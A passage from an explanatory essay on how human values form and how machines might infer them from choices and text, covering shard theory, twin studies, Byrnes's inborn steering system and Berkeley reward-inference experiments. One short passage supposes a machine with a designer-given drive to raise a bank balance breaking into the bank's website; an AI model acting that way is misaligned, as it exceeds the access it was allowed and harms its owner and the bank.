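Turner and Pope also proposed a theory of how values do form. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, describes values as influences on decisions, called shards, that become active in particular contexts. Suppose a woman tells a joke and her friend smiles. The smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the idea of telling a joke or of meeting the friend. After many such rewards, she has a general tendency to seek out her friend and do friendly things. In this example, genes had to provide only a response to smiles and a way of learning from it.

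*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the same account to machines trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen the behaviour that led to them. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) gives language a larger role. It proposes that values are mainly verbal concepts, which people absorb without needing rewards, and that low-level rewards then tie these concepts to behaviour. On this view, a child could learn what people mean by "justice" long before caring about it. The essay calls itself "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects". Both accounts describe how values could form, but separate evidence would be needed to show that they do form that way.

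### Heritable values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory comes close to treating the mind as a blank slate, and that twin studies contradict the theory. These studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose scores on a political questionnaire correlate at 0.6 between identical twins and at 0.4 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.4, which is usually taken to mean that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in scores.

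Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits, which found that heritability averaged 0.49 and that growing up in the same home usually had a negligible effect. Miller says political values are about 40% heritable and that moral, religious and economic values are heritable too.

Heritability describes why people in a particular population differ, not how anyone comes to have a value. If everybody cared equally about their children, twin studies would find no variation to attribute to genes, even if genes alone made people care. A trait can also be heritable without genes containing anything about it. Miller's list includes compulsive internet use, but there was no internet when human genes evolved. Genes presumably affect something more general, such as how strongly a person responds to quick rewards, which the internet provides in abundance. Political views could be heritable in a similarly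 indirect way.

Fuentes and Bird (2022) go further and deny that heritability measures how much variation is due to genes. But the usual reading is enough to answer this part of Miller's case. Pope had expected genes to explain about half of the variation in values, so the twin studies did not surprise Pope. The studies don't give the theory much support either, since Pope says it predicts no specific level of heritability.

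Miller also points out that heritability often rises with age. The heritability of intelligence goes from about 20% in infancy to 80% in adulthood, though one might expect genes to matter less as experience accumulates. But inborn rewards could also produce this pattern, because they keep working throughout life, and some change as the body develops, as sexual desire does at puberty. Adults have also had more chances than children to find a way of life that suits them. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, imagines a girl whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but who never encounters such ideas in her sheltered childhood. When she encounters them as an adult, she adopts and keeps them.

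Miller also objects that the argument proves too much, since genes build hearts and spines without having access to the finished organs. Turner's defenders reply that they accept that evolution can favour people who avoid dying, and are asking what process in the growing brain produces this result. A heart forms in much the same place and shape in nearly everyone, but the neurons for a learned concept may not. Miller answers that genes routinely rely on regular features of the environment, so something that all children learn can still be an evolved adaptation. By this point the two sides mostly agree about the facts, but Miller worries that people who call a trait "learned" will stop asking what it evolved to do.

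### An inborn system that steers learning

Byrnes works out a middle position in more detail. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026) estimates that over 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, produces nothing useful until it learns to. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth. Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (2026) calls the larger part the Learning Subsystem and the smaller part the Steering Subsystem.

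The steering part has its own connections to the senses. In mice, a dark shape that expands overhead triggers a brainstem circuit that makes them run, which helps them escape birds of prey. The visual cortex could not reliably trigger this response, because it might not have learned the pattern yet, and the neurons that eventually represent it could be anywhere. The steering part also sends rewards to the learning part. Byrnes suggests, as a simplification, that differences in these rewards explain why similar learning systems lead squirrels to bury nuts and people to seek status.

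The learning part has an inborn layout and inborn learning rules, so it is not a blank slate. Learning from scratch can even produce behaviour that most people would call innate. Byrnes imagines a bird that is born able to judge whether a song is good but not knowing how to sing one. Without ever hearing another bird, it tries out sounds until it produces a song it judges to be good.

Inborn circuits can also come to respond to learned concepts. Suppose that genes build a predictor for the taste of sugar, and experience determines which sights and thoughts the predictor relies on. After a person has eaten cake enough times, the thought of cake will activate the predictor, even though no gene specified where in the brain the concept of cake would be.

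The evidence for this division of the brain is suggestive. Newborns' movements seem to depend mainly on the lower parts of the brain. Some of the brain's fine wiring also appears random, and fruit flies with identical genes differ in the wiring of a comparable structure. But a three-month-old baby has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, so it is hard to establish which abilities are inborn. Byrnes is confident mainly because the hypothesis has helped explain many other facts about the brain, but that is harder for outsiders to assess. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* adopts the division and links it to an earlier proposal that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals. Byrnes expects Steven Pinker and Joshua Tenenbaum, among others, to reject it.

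Social values are the hardest to explain in this way. A brainstem circuit could detect a scream, but status and guilt involve concepts that only the learning part of the brain has. Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025) gives examples of how inborn reactions might connect to such concepts, to illustrate what researchers should look for. Nobody has found the actual mechanism yet, so it is uncertain how much inborn machinery human kindness requires.

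### Understanding values and having them

High-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom Byrnes has known well, can correctly answer questions about what is fair or honourable, but the answers don't move them. Byrnes concludes that a desire to behave ethically depends on inborn social drives, and that intelligence can't replace them.

A prior about other people's values helps an observer interpret what they do, while a drive makes the observer want something. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about interpreting people, so it doesn't show that an interpreter needs human drives. Shard theory is about how people come to want things, so even if it is right, it doesn't identify which of Nora's choices were mistakes.

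In people, the same inborn rewards may both shape a child's own values and help her understand other people's. If most people have similar inborn rewards, a child who assumes that others are like her will often be right, and genes don't have to supply a separate theory of human values. A machine that feels neither pain nor hunger can't rely on this assumption. It might not need to, since sociopaths can apparently learn to understand social feelings that they largely lack.

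### Drives and experience for machines

If a modest set of drives and an ordinary upbringing are enough to give people their values, engineers may not have to write out a list of human values. They would still need to build in something specific to the subject, because a reward for smiles is about people in a way that a preference for simple explanations is not. Byrnes expects future machines that learn as brains do to get only some of the necessary drives:

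| Kind of drive | Example | Present in people? | Present in such machines by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity | Yes | Yes |
| Other human drives | Sympathy, guilt, hunger | Usually | No |
| Drives that designers invent | Increasing a bank balance | No | Yes |

Designers would add curiosity because the machine wouldn't work without it. They could leave out sympathy, which nobody yet knows how to program, and still have a capable machine. A drive to increase a bank balance is easy to program and would serve the machine's owner well until the machine could break into the bank's website. This is a forecast, and developers could choose differently, but it shows why the human case offers little reassurance by itself.

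A machine given the right drives would also need the right experience to learn human values. A child's values form over years of depending on other people, and the smiles a child sees usually come from someone who is pleased. A machine with the same reward for smiles might learn that photographs of smiles produce it just as well, much as a chick can imprint on a human and follow them.

Pope is somewhat encouraged by how much people vary. In a random sample of 1,024 people, the most caring person is far more caring than the typical one, and ten yes/no choices are enough to single that person out. Fairly small adjustments to the process that produces human values might therefore produce much kinder values. A critic replied that this works only because the sample consists of people. Among 1,024 agents drawn at random from all possible designs, probably none would care about humans at all. Pope's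 argument is thus useful to designers who can already build something that develops roughly as a person does.

Engineers, unlike genes, can examine a network after training, correct it and train it again, with as many labelled examples as they can afford. But training on labelled examples resembles the proposal that genes might encode ten pictures of trees, and it has the same weakness, because the network may learn a different concept that fits all the examples.

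## Experiments that infer rewards from choices

Most of the theorems about reward functions describe worst cases, in which a tiny error in the decision model ruins what the learner infers. Between 2019 and 2022, Anca Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published several studies of how much these errors matter in more ordinary cases.

Nearly all of these studies use simulated people, because a researcher has to know the true reward function to check an inferred one. Chan, Critch and Dragan point out in *Human irrationality* (2021) that asking real people for their reward functions wouldn't solve this, because the researcher would still have to guess which biases affected the answers. So researchers choose a reward function, program an agent to pursue it in some flawed way, and test whether a learner can recover it from the agent's behaviour. This makes errors easy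 to measure, but the agents have only the flaws that researchers thought to program, and their "values" are usually a handful of numbers.

### A slightly wrong decision model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, started with a worst case. Suppose a man can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1. He likes low settings, but he also has a compulsion to choose settings extremely close to 1. That range is so narrow that he rarely lands in it, so a model that leaves out the compulsion predicts his choices almost perfectly. But if a learner using that model observes only one setting, and it falls in that range, the learner will wrongly infer that he likes high settings.

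Hong and colleagues prove that a learner can infer a badly wrong reward even when its model of how a person chooses is almost exactly right. If the options form a continuous range, then for any set of observed choices and any level of model accuracy, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value. However, this person would have to depart from the model on exactly the choices that the learner observed, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

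For better-behaved people they prove a reassuring bound:

average of (inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D measures how much worse the assumed model predicts the person's choices than a perfect model would, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant c measures how sharply choices distinguish between similar reward functions. Because the bound is on the squared error, the limit on the error itself shrinks more slowly than D. If c is 2 and D is 0.04, the typical error can be as large as 0.2, and cutting D to 0.01 only lowers that limit to 0.1.

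The bound needs two assumptions. The first is that a single reward function explains the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity that remains even when the decision model is known. The second, called log-concavity, means roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception, a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

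They tested the bound on simulated walkers who could stop at a nearby spot worth 1 point or cross dangerous ground to reach a goal worth 3. The learner had to infer the goal's value. Some walkers underestimated their 30% chance of slipping, and others cared too little about the future. In a second task, the video game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from how a pilot flew. In both tasks, small errors in the decision model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

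Ten real people also played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players and treated its behavior as the true human behavior. They then gave the learner a series of decision models, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to an exact copy of the network. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the model improved, with no sudden failures.

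This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The learner had to find a single number, and the researchers could build better models of the players because they knew where the players were trying to land. Nobody has that advantage with Nora, because her aim is what's in dispute.

### A driver who doesn't plan ahead

Chan and colleagues studied a larger error, in which the learner assumes the wrong kind of decision model. They also found that rewards can be easier to infer from the choices of irrational people than from those of rational people.

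In one simulation, a driver has to merge between two other cars. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whether they care a lot about speed or only a little, so an observer can learn almost nothing about that preference from the manoeuvre. A driver who plans only three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake the car in front if they care enough about speed, and otherwise merges.

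The learner had to choose between four possible sets of preferences, so a guess would give the right one a probability of 25%. When the learner knew how far ahead the driver planned, watching the three-step driver typically raised this probability to about 50%. Watching the five-step driver raised it to 44%, and watching the seven-step driver left it at 25%. In other tests, on small random environments, Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality. Given enough data and the right degree of bias, seven of them could reveal more about the reward function than perfect rationality did. A perfectly rational person may have the same best plan under many different reward functions, while a biased person's mistakes can depend on what they want.

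The learner gains this advantage only if it accounts for the bias. In a grid task, a short-sighted walker heads for a small reward nearby because it doesn't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A learner that assumes the walker is Boltzmann-rational will infer that the walker compared the two rewards and that the nearby one is almost as good. This wrong assumption did far more damage than the biases themselves, and learners that made it about biased agents sometimes did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their prior.

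An approximate model of an agent's bias often worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. This was usually true when the model had the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, and also true when it used the wrong mathematical form of short-sightedness for a short-sighted agent. A rough account of how people go wrong was therefore enough to help. Such an account is a domain-specific prior about human choice, but it doesn't specify what people value.

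Even the noise level can matter. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022), which includes a study with real people, reports that overestimating how reliably people choose can do serious harm, and that estimating reliability separately for each type of feedback helps. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong noise level only rescales the inferred rewards, because the theorem assumes unlimited data. Suppose a learner sees Ben take tuna just once and is considering whether he likes it 1 point more than anchovies or 1 point less. If β is 1, the choice favours tuna by 2.7 to 1. A learner that assumes β is 5 will think it favours tuna by 148 to 1, even though Ben may have picked up the wrong can.

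### Options the person never had

If a canteen has run out of meat and the learner has no record of this, it can wrongly infer that a diner avoids meat. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020). In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they don't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

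Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes across grids that contained lava, and gave the learner a mistaken list of the routes available. They measured regret, the value lost by acting on the resulting inference instead of the one the learner would have made with the correct list. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake:

| The learner's list of options | Was the best option really available to the person? | Average regret |
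|---|---|---:|
| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some | No | 0.23 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong list usually made no difference to what the learner did. Some mistakes helped by chance. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's list with the learner's turns one kind of mistake into the other.

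The results in the last row are much worse, with regret as high as 24.7. In one example, a person who dislikes long walks and lava has only two routes, both long and covered in lava, and takes the slightly better one. The learner's set of possible routes leaves out the worse one and wrongly includes several shorter ones with less lava. The person's route is the longest in that set and has the most lava, so the learner infers that they enjoy long walks through lava.

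Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming too many options, since this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. That is sensible, but it wouldn't have helped the peanut buyer, whose robot already assumed too many. Most of the lists of options in the experiment were random, so the averages don't show how often real learners would make each mistake. The missing information is about the person's situation and attention, not their values. A shop can record what was on the shelf more easily than what a customer noticed.

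### Learning the biases from data

Designers could let the learner infer human biases instead of programming in a list of them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that learned how an agent turns rewards into actions. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that doesn't account for people's tendency to underestimate how long things take might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

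As in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the learner can't separate rewards from biases without a further assumption. Shah and colleagues tried two such assumptions. In one version, the learner was given the agent's rewards in 7,000 tasks and had to infer them in 1,000 others. In the other, it was given no information about rewards, but its network started out imitating a rational agent and then adjusted to the observed behaviour. Both versions assumed that an agent has the same biases in every task.

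The researchers tested 12 simulated agents, including short-sighted, overconfident and noisy ones. They scored each inferred reward function by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by following it, as a percentage of the maximum:

| What the learner assumed about the agent | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Perfectly rational | 67% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Biases learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
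| Biases learned, starting from a rational agent | 85–86% |
| Biases learned, with no such start | −4% to 3% |

Without the rational starting point, the inferred rewards were useless. Yet when the researchers moved the walls, one of these learners predicted 72% of the rational agent's actions, against about 63% for the learners that had started from a rational agent. Its reward score was 2.6% for all 12 agents, which suggests that the rewards it inferred hardly depended on what the agents did. Like the degenerate explanations of Nora, it predicted behaviour well without identifying what the agent wanted.

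Learning the biases also had a drawback, because the network was an imperfect planner. For a rational agent, an exact planning method scored 98%, while the learned ones scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the time being, designers needed to compromise between learning biases and building in known ones. But the exact method scored only 9% when the agent had ordinary Boltzmann noise, so its advantage depended on its assumptions being right.

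The general assumption that people are roughly rational was enough to keep these learners from failing. Telling them what people wanted in thousands of cases gives them information that is much more specific to values, and it requires that somebody already know what people want. Yet it raised the average score by only about four percentage points more than the general assumption did.

### People who are still learning

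All of these methods assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. But someone who has just joined a music service may not yet know what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. They answer with theorems, and the answer depends on how the person learns.

Suppose the observer knows only that the person's choices improve until, on average, they are almost as good as always choosing the best option. The observer can then identify the person's favourite but, as with the woman who always drinks tea, can't reliably tell how the person feels about anything else.

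The observer can do better if the person's estimates of their own rewards become accurate and they choose Boltzmann-rationally. It can count how often the person picks each option, then use the Boltzmann formula to infer the difference in reward from those frequencies. Suppose a listener picks between jazz and rock at random for the first 100 songs, then realises that jazz is worth 1 point more and chooses it 73% of the time (with β = 1). The observer would estimate the difference at about 0.89 after 1,000 songs and about 0.99 after 10,000, because the early random choices make up a shrinking share of the count.

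The guarantee gets weaker when the person rarely picks some option, and it doesn't cover options they never try. The observer also has to know β. None of these assumptions is specific to values, but the assumption that people eventually learn what they want is a strong one. It is more plausible for music, which a person chooses thousands of times, than for a career, which they choose perhaps twice.

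### Separating preferences from beliefs

A driver who avoids the motorway may dislike motorways or may expect a traffic jam. Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed, and the back road always takes 35. If the driver thinks there is a 20% chance of a jam, they expect the motorway to take 28 minutes, so taking the back road suggests that they dislike the motorway enough to spend an extra 7 minutes avoiding it. If they think the chance is 50%, they expect the motorway to take 40 minutes, so saving time is enough to explain the choice.

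Economists have long tried to infer preferences and beliefs together from people's choices, and Rawat and Rust compare their methods with those of machine learning. Economists often separate the two by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the odds match the real odds. The researcher can then measure how often the motorway is jammed and attribute the rest of the behaviour to preferences. This general assumption about beliefs fails when people are systematically wrong, like Hong and colleagues' walkers who underestimated their chance of slipping. The researcher would then mistake the walkers' overconfidence for a strong desire to reach the goal.

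The economists' standard model also gives the Boltzmann formula a different meaning. It assumes that people always choose what is best for them, but for reasons the researcher can't fully observe. If these hidden reasons follow a certain probability distribution, the choices look exactly like those of a Boltzmann-rational person. So when Ben takes tuna on 27% of his visits, the choice data can't show whether he picked up the wrong can or had a guest who hates anchovies. A helpful machine would put the tuna back in the first case and leave it in the basket in the second.

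The Google Maps model shows that inference from real choices can work at a very large scale. Rawat and Rust report that it has 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Nobody knows the travellers' true reward functions, so this is evidence that the inferred preferences are useful for recommending routes, which is a weaker result than recovering what travellers value.

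### Asking about what the demonstrations left open

When observed choices don't settle what a person values, the learner can also ask them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe a person teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. The person takes care to keep the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. A standard learner could take this as evidence that distance to people doesn't matter.

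Merker and colleagues' robot sorts the features of the task into three groups and treats each group differently:

- For features that the person demonstrated carefully, it keeps what it learned.
- For relevant features that the person neglected, it discards what it seemed to learn and starts again.
- For irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table, it assumes a weight near zero.

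It then shows the person pairs of movements that differ mainly in the neglected features and asks which one they prefer. It can also tell the person which features to focus on.

In simulations, robots that sorted the features in this way scored 13% higher than standard ones after five questions and 11% higher after ten. In a study with 12 people, the sorting and the instructions about what to focus on each improved the inferred rewards, and using both worked best. But the researchers told the participants which goals to use when answering, and told the robot which features had been neglected. So the study tested whether a robot could recover an assigned goal with accurate hints, not whether it could discover what the participants themselves cared about.

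Focusing on one feature also had a drawback. In simulations where the person had neglected only one feature, the robots that gave instructions improved quickly and then got worse. By asking questions, they learned how the person felt about that feature but not how to weigh it against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature, and another preferred to balance the features themselves. This problem would be more serious for moral values, because people often disagree mainly about how to balance them, as in Saxe's story about the bus ticket.

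The robot's prior in this case partly concerns what people care about. The researchers supplied a list of candidate features, and in the simulations a language model used a description of the task to judge which features were likely to be irrelevant. So some of the necessary knowledge about human concerns came from text, and an engineer didn't have to write it down.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with values more directly. Their method starts with a list of names for the values that matter in a situation, then learns what each value means there and how much weight each agent gives it. They test it on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers in a road network based on Shanghai's. The method assumes an agent's reward is a weighted sum of the named values, so people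 still have to decide which values go on the list.

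## Text as evidence about values

A record of Nora's choices at work includes salad and cake, but it can't show whether eating the cake was a lapse or a harmless treat. Her remark "I shouldn't have eaten that" suggests a lapse, while a colleague's "leave her alone, it's one slice" suggests a harmless treat. Language models learn from a vast number of such remarks in novels, advice columns and online quarrels. Text may therefore supply many of the normative assumptions that behaviour alone doesn't provide.

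### What choices leave out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) argues that preferences record only part of what people value. A preference ranks one option above another but omits the reason. Suppose two people turn down the same job, one because of the long hours and the other because the firm sells tobacco. Their preferences match until the firm offers shorter hours, and only someone who knew their reasons could have predicted that they would then differ.

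Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. People judge the options by concepts such as honesty or health, weigh these judgments against each other where they can, and then choose. Sometimes they can't weigh them. For example, a person may have to choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a rich country without political freedom, and find neither option better. This differs from indifference, because adding £100 to one option would decide the choice for an indifferent person but probably not for this one. A standard reward function can't represent the difference, since it gives every option a number.

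Choices may also reveal too little about the concepts themselves. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, an observer has to know what the other person was trying to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models could learn roughly what such concepts mean from how people use the words. Some evidence supports this. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers could read broad moral categories from the internal activity of a model that nobody had trained on moral labels. So a general learner can acquire moral distinctions from text. The same paper warns that mostly English text can skew a model towards the values of rich Western societies.

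LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. Parents already face a version of the problem, because they raise agents of human-level intelligence whose values may differ from their own, and they rely heavily on talking. Language conveys much more about thoughts and feelings than gestures or behaviour do, and people can combine words to describe a goal in as much detail as they like. This is good evidence for LaCroix's fallback position, that language is very useful, but weaker evidence that alignment requires it.

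### Taking people at their word

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers what people say as well as what they do, so a learner that uses text still has to assume that people's statements about their values and mistakes are usually true. But relying on this assumption replaces a long list of assumptions about biases with a short list about honesty and self-knowledge.

I think this is progress, because a machine that can assume ordinary remarks are usually sincere gets millions of labelled examples from that one assumption. People also lie, flatter and boast, so the machine would have to allow for exceptions. It could work out which statements to discount from remarks such as "she only said that to be polite".

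This method can correct errors that somebody noticed and wrote about. It works less well for errors that nearly everyone shares, or for flattering things people like to believe about themselves. *fragility of value vs llms* raises the objection that a text predictor will repeat the dominant theory of human values even if it has learned that people really value something else. For instance, if people often write that money doesn't matter and then take the better-paid job, the predictor will repeat that claim about money.

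*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) lists other problems with treating any text about values as a record of values. When researchers ask people what they value, some reply with slogans such as "Family Values", which may express a considered position or just show which side they are on. Short principles can also be read in several ways. If a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas without the answers.

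More questions would help, but someone has to choose them. Edelman and colleagues point out that you might learn whether a person values integrity by asking about telling the truth when it is unkind, or keeping a promise under pressure. Only someone who already understands integrity would know to ask these questions. A language model may have learned enough from text to choose them, in which case the prior is specific to values but no engineer wrote it.

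Edelman and colleagues describe a method of asking people what they would pay attention to in a difficult choice. Participants considered how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The aim was to get past answers such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice" to what people look for in a good response, such as compassion. Under this method, something counts as a value only if a person uses it in choosing and doesn't want it merely as a means to something else. This criterion is a sensible way to filter out slogans, but it is also a normative assumption that the designers chose.

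Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming instead that people make good use of limited time and attention, an assumption called resource rationality. A learner that assumes this can treat many mistakes as the result of shortcuts and give more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. In Nora's case, it would favour what she says after reflection over what she does when the cake arrives. However, it couldn't show that her reflections express her own values rather than guilt picked up from magazines.

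### Two worlds with the same archive

In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (October 2026), Alpay and Alpay prove a simple limit on what a machine can learn from a personal archive. Their example is a diarist who is deciding whether to join a church and whose diary describes, among other things, a pleasant meal with two missionaries. Two possible worlds could produce exactly the same diary, messages and reports of feelings but differ in a preference about commitment that the diarist has not yet expressed. Because of that preference, the diarist would be better off joining in one world and not joining in the other.

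Any procedure that sees only the archive must behave the same way in both worlds. Suppose it recommends joining with probability p and not joining with probability q. It is right with probability p in the first world and q in the second. Since p + q can't be more than 1, the procedure is right no more than half the time in at least one world, however many entries about the same dinner the archive contains. Tossing a coin achieves this limit in both worlds, while always recommending that the diarist join is always right in the first and always wrong in the second.

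The proof is sound, but it depends heavily on the premise that both worlds would produce the same diary. Two worlds that differ in something as important as a wish for commitment would usually produce slightly different diaries, so a longer diary would help. The result also applies only to the world in which the procedure does worse. If one world is far more likely than the other, a procedure with the right prior will usually be right.

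Alpay and Alpay list three ways to resolve the ambiguity: the machine can get a direct and reliable statement of the preference, someone can intervene and see how the diarist responds, or there may be good grounds for excluding one of the worlds. The jammed door in Maya's building was an intervention, and the limit on the size of her rewards was a way of excluding possibilities.

Asking the diarist is usually easiest, but the answer has to be reliable. Alpay and Alpay also prove that a digital signature can't show whether a statement is true, because the signer could mistakenly sign the same words if they were false. Relying on the diarist's answer therefore also requires the assumption that people know and say what they want.

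Repetition is another trap. A diary might contain a remark, an AI system's summary of it and a later summary of that summary, all of which go back to a single source. Alpay and Alpay tested a small language model on 32 invented cases, asking each question with the two answers in both orders. They then added summaries that contradicted the original record:

| Copies of the false summary | Correct answers out of 64, with sources labelled | Correct answers out of 64, with summaries removed |
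|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 34 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 45 |

With five copies, the model did no better than guessing, even though the labels showed that every copy came from the record it contradicted. The model had only half a billion parameters, and even without summaries it changed its answer in 19 of 32 cases when the options swapped places. Larger models may well do better. But any learner that treats copies as independent evidence will be too confident about whatever people or machines repeat most often.

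### Values that people have never shown

People can't describe their reactions to things nobody has thought of, however much they write. De Font-Reaulx calls the task of predicting these reactions the value generalization problem. The problem becomes more serious as machines become more capable. A music player only has to predict someone's taste in music, while a machine that could change the climate would have to predict how people feel about outcomes that have never occurred.

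The proposed solution is to work out most values from a smaller number of basic ones, as people do when they predict that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the sum covers the other outcomes that o makes more or less likely. For each of these,

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)].

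The first bracket is the expected value if o happens, and the second is the expected value if it doesn't. The probabilities are the person's own beliefs.

De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who is considering a flu vaccination. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine would cut her risk from 15% to 5%. Her expected value is then −5 with the vaccine (the first bracket) and −15 without it (the second), so the impact is 10. If her dislike of needles makes r −2, the vaccination is worth 8 to her. If she thought she was immune to flu, the impact would be zero, and she would have no reason to get vaccinated.

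The reasoning also works in reverse. If Miriam gets vaccinated, an observer can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and then predict that she will stay away from a colleague who has it. A learner that records only that vaccination is rewarding can't make this inference and might go on offering her flu jabs after flu has died out.

Text has a large advantage over behaviour as evidence about values, because people give their reasons in it. De Font-Reaulx quotes a passage in which David Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, and when asked why, he says that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. His first two answers describe a chain of values that an observer might need years to work out from his behaviour.

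But the chain has to end in some values that the formula can't supply. De Font-Reaulx lists things that people value, including burgers, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and Liverpool scoring. If people value most of these for their own sake, each needs its own r, and the formula saves little work. The scorpion example shows that some values follow from others, but not how many don't. De Font-Reaulx also reports that the simplest candidate for a common basis, pleasure and pain, has proved empirically implausible.

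False beliefs cause a different difficulty. Suppose the vaccine lowers Miriam's risk of flu from 15% to 5%, but she thinks it raises her risk from 5% to 15%. The vaccination's impact is −10 by her beliefs and +10 by the true probabilities. The formula can produce both numbers, but it doesn't determine which one a machine should act on.

### Predicting one person's answers

Nearly everyone dislikes scorpions in the bedroom, so guessing correctly about a stranger is easy. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, tested predictions about matters on which people differ. They used the World Values Survey, which has asked more than 93,000 people in over 70 countries about religion, politics, trust and similar subjects. They turned each person's answers into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death".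 A language model then read up to 200 of one person's statements and predicted that person's answers to other questions. They tested the models on 800 people:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| Picking at random | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, told only demographic facts | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, given 50 of the person's statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, given 200 statements | 63.5% |
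| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given 200 statements | 64.7% |
| Most common answer among all the other people | 65.0% |
| Small language model trained on other people's answers | 73.6% |
| Most common answer among the people most like this one | 73.7% |

After reading 200 statements, the best of these models did no better than a rule that ignored the person and gave everyone the most popular answer, so 65% is a poor result on this test. The models are from 2024, and their scores don't show what current ones could do.

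The statements helped a lot on some subjects and not at all on others. With 200 statements, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 37% to 73% on religious values, stayed at 58% on economic values, and went from 80% to 79% on happiness and well-being. Apparently, it is much easier to infer a person's religious views from their other views than it is to infer their economic views.

De Font-Reaulx doubts that statistics about other people can solve the general problem, because many situations are too personal or too new to have precedents. In this survey, however, statistics worked best. The most successful method found the people who had given the most similar answers and copied whatever most of them said. It used no theory of values and relied on tens of thousands of other people's answers to the same questions, so it would have nothing to copy if a question were about something nobody had considered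 before.

The test also treats survey answers as sincere. A model that scored 100% would have predicted every answer, including those people gave to look respectable.

### Old concepts in new situations

Some researchers hope to avoid having to teach machines human values. One proposal is to train a machine to truthfully answer factual questions, such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", and leave questions such as "Should we go ahead with this plan?" to people. The machine would still need to learn human concepts.

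Miles and Flint, two AI safety researchers, argue that this separation fails in unfamiliar situations. When people meet something that their concepts don't fit, they change the concepts in ways that depend on what they care about. A learner trained only on value-neutral questions and answers would learn people's present concepts but not how people would extend them.

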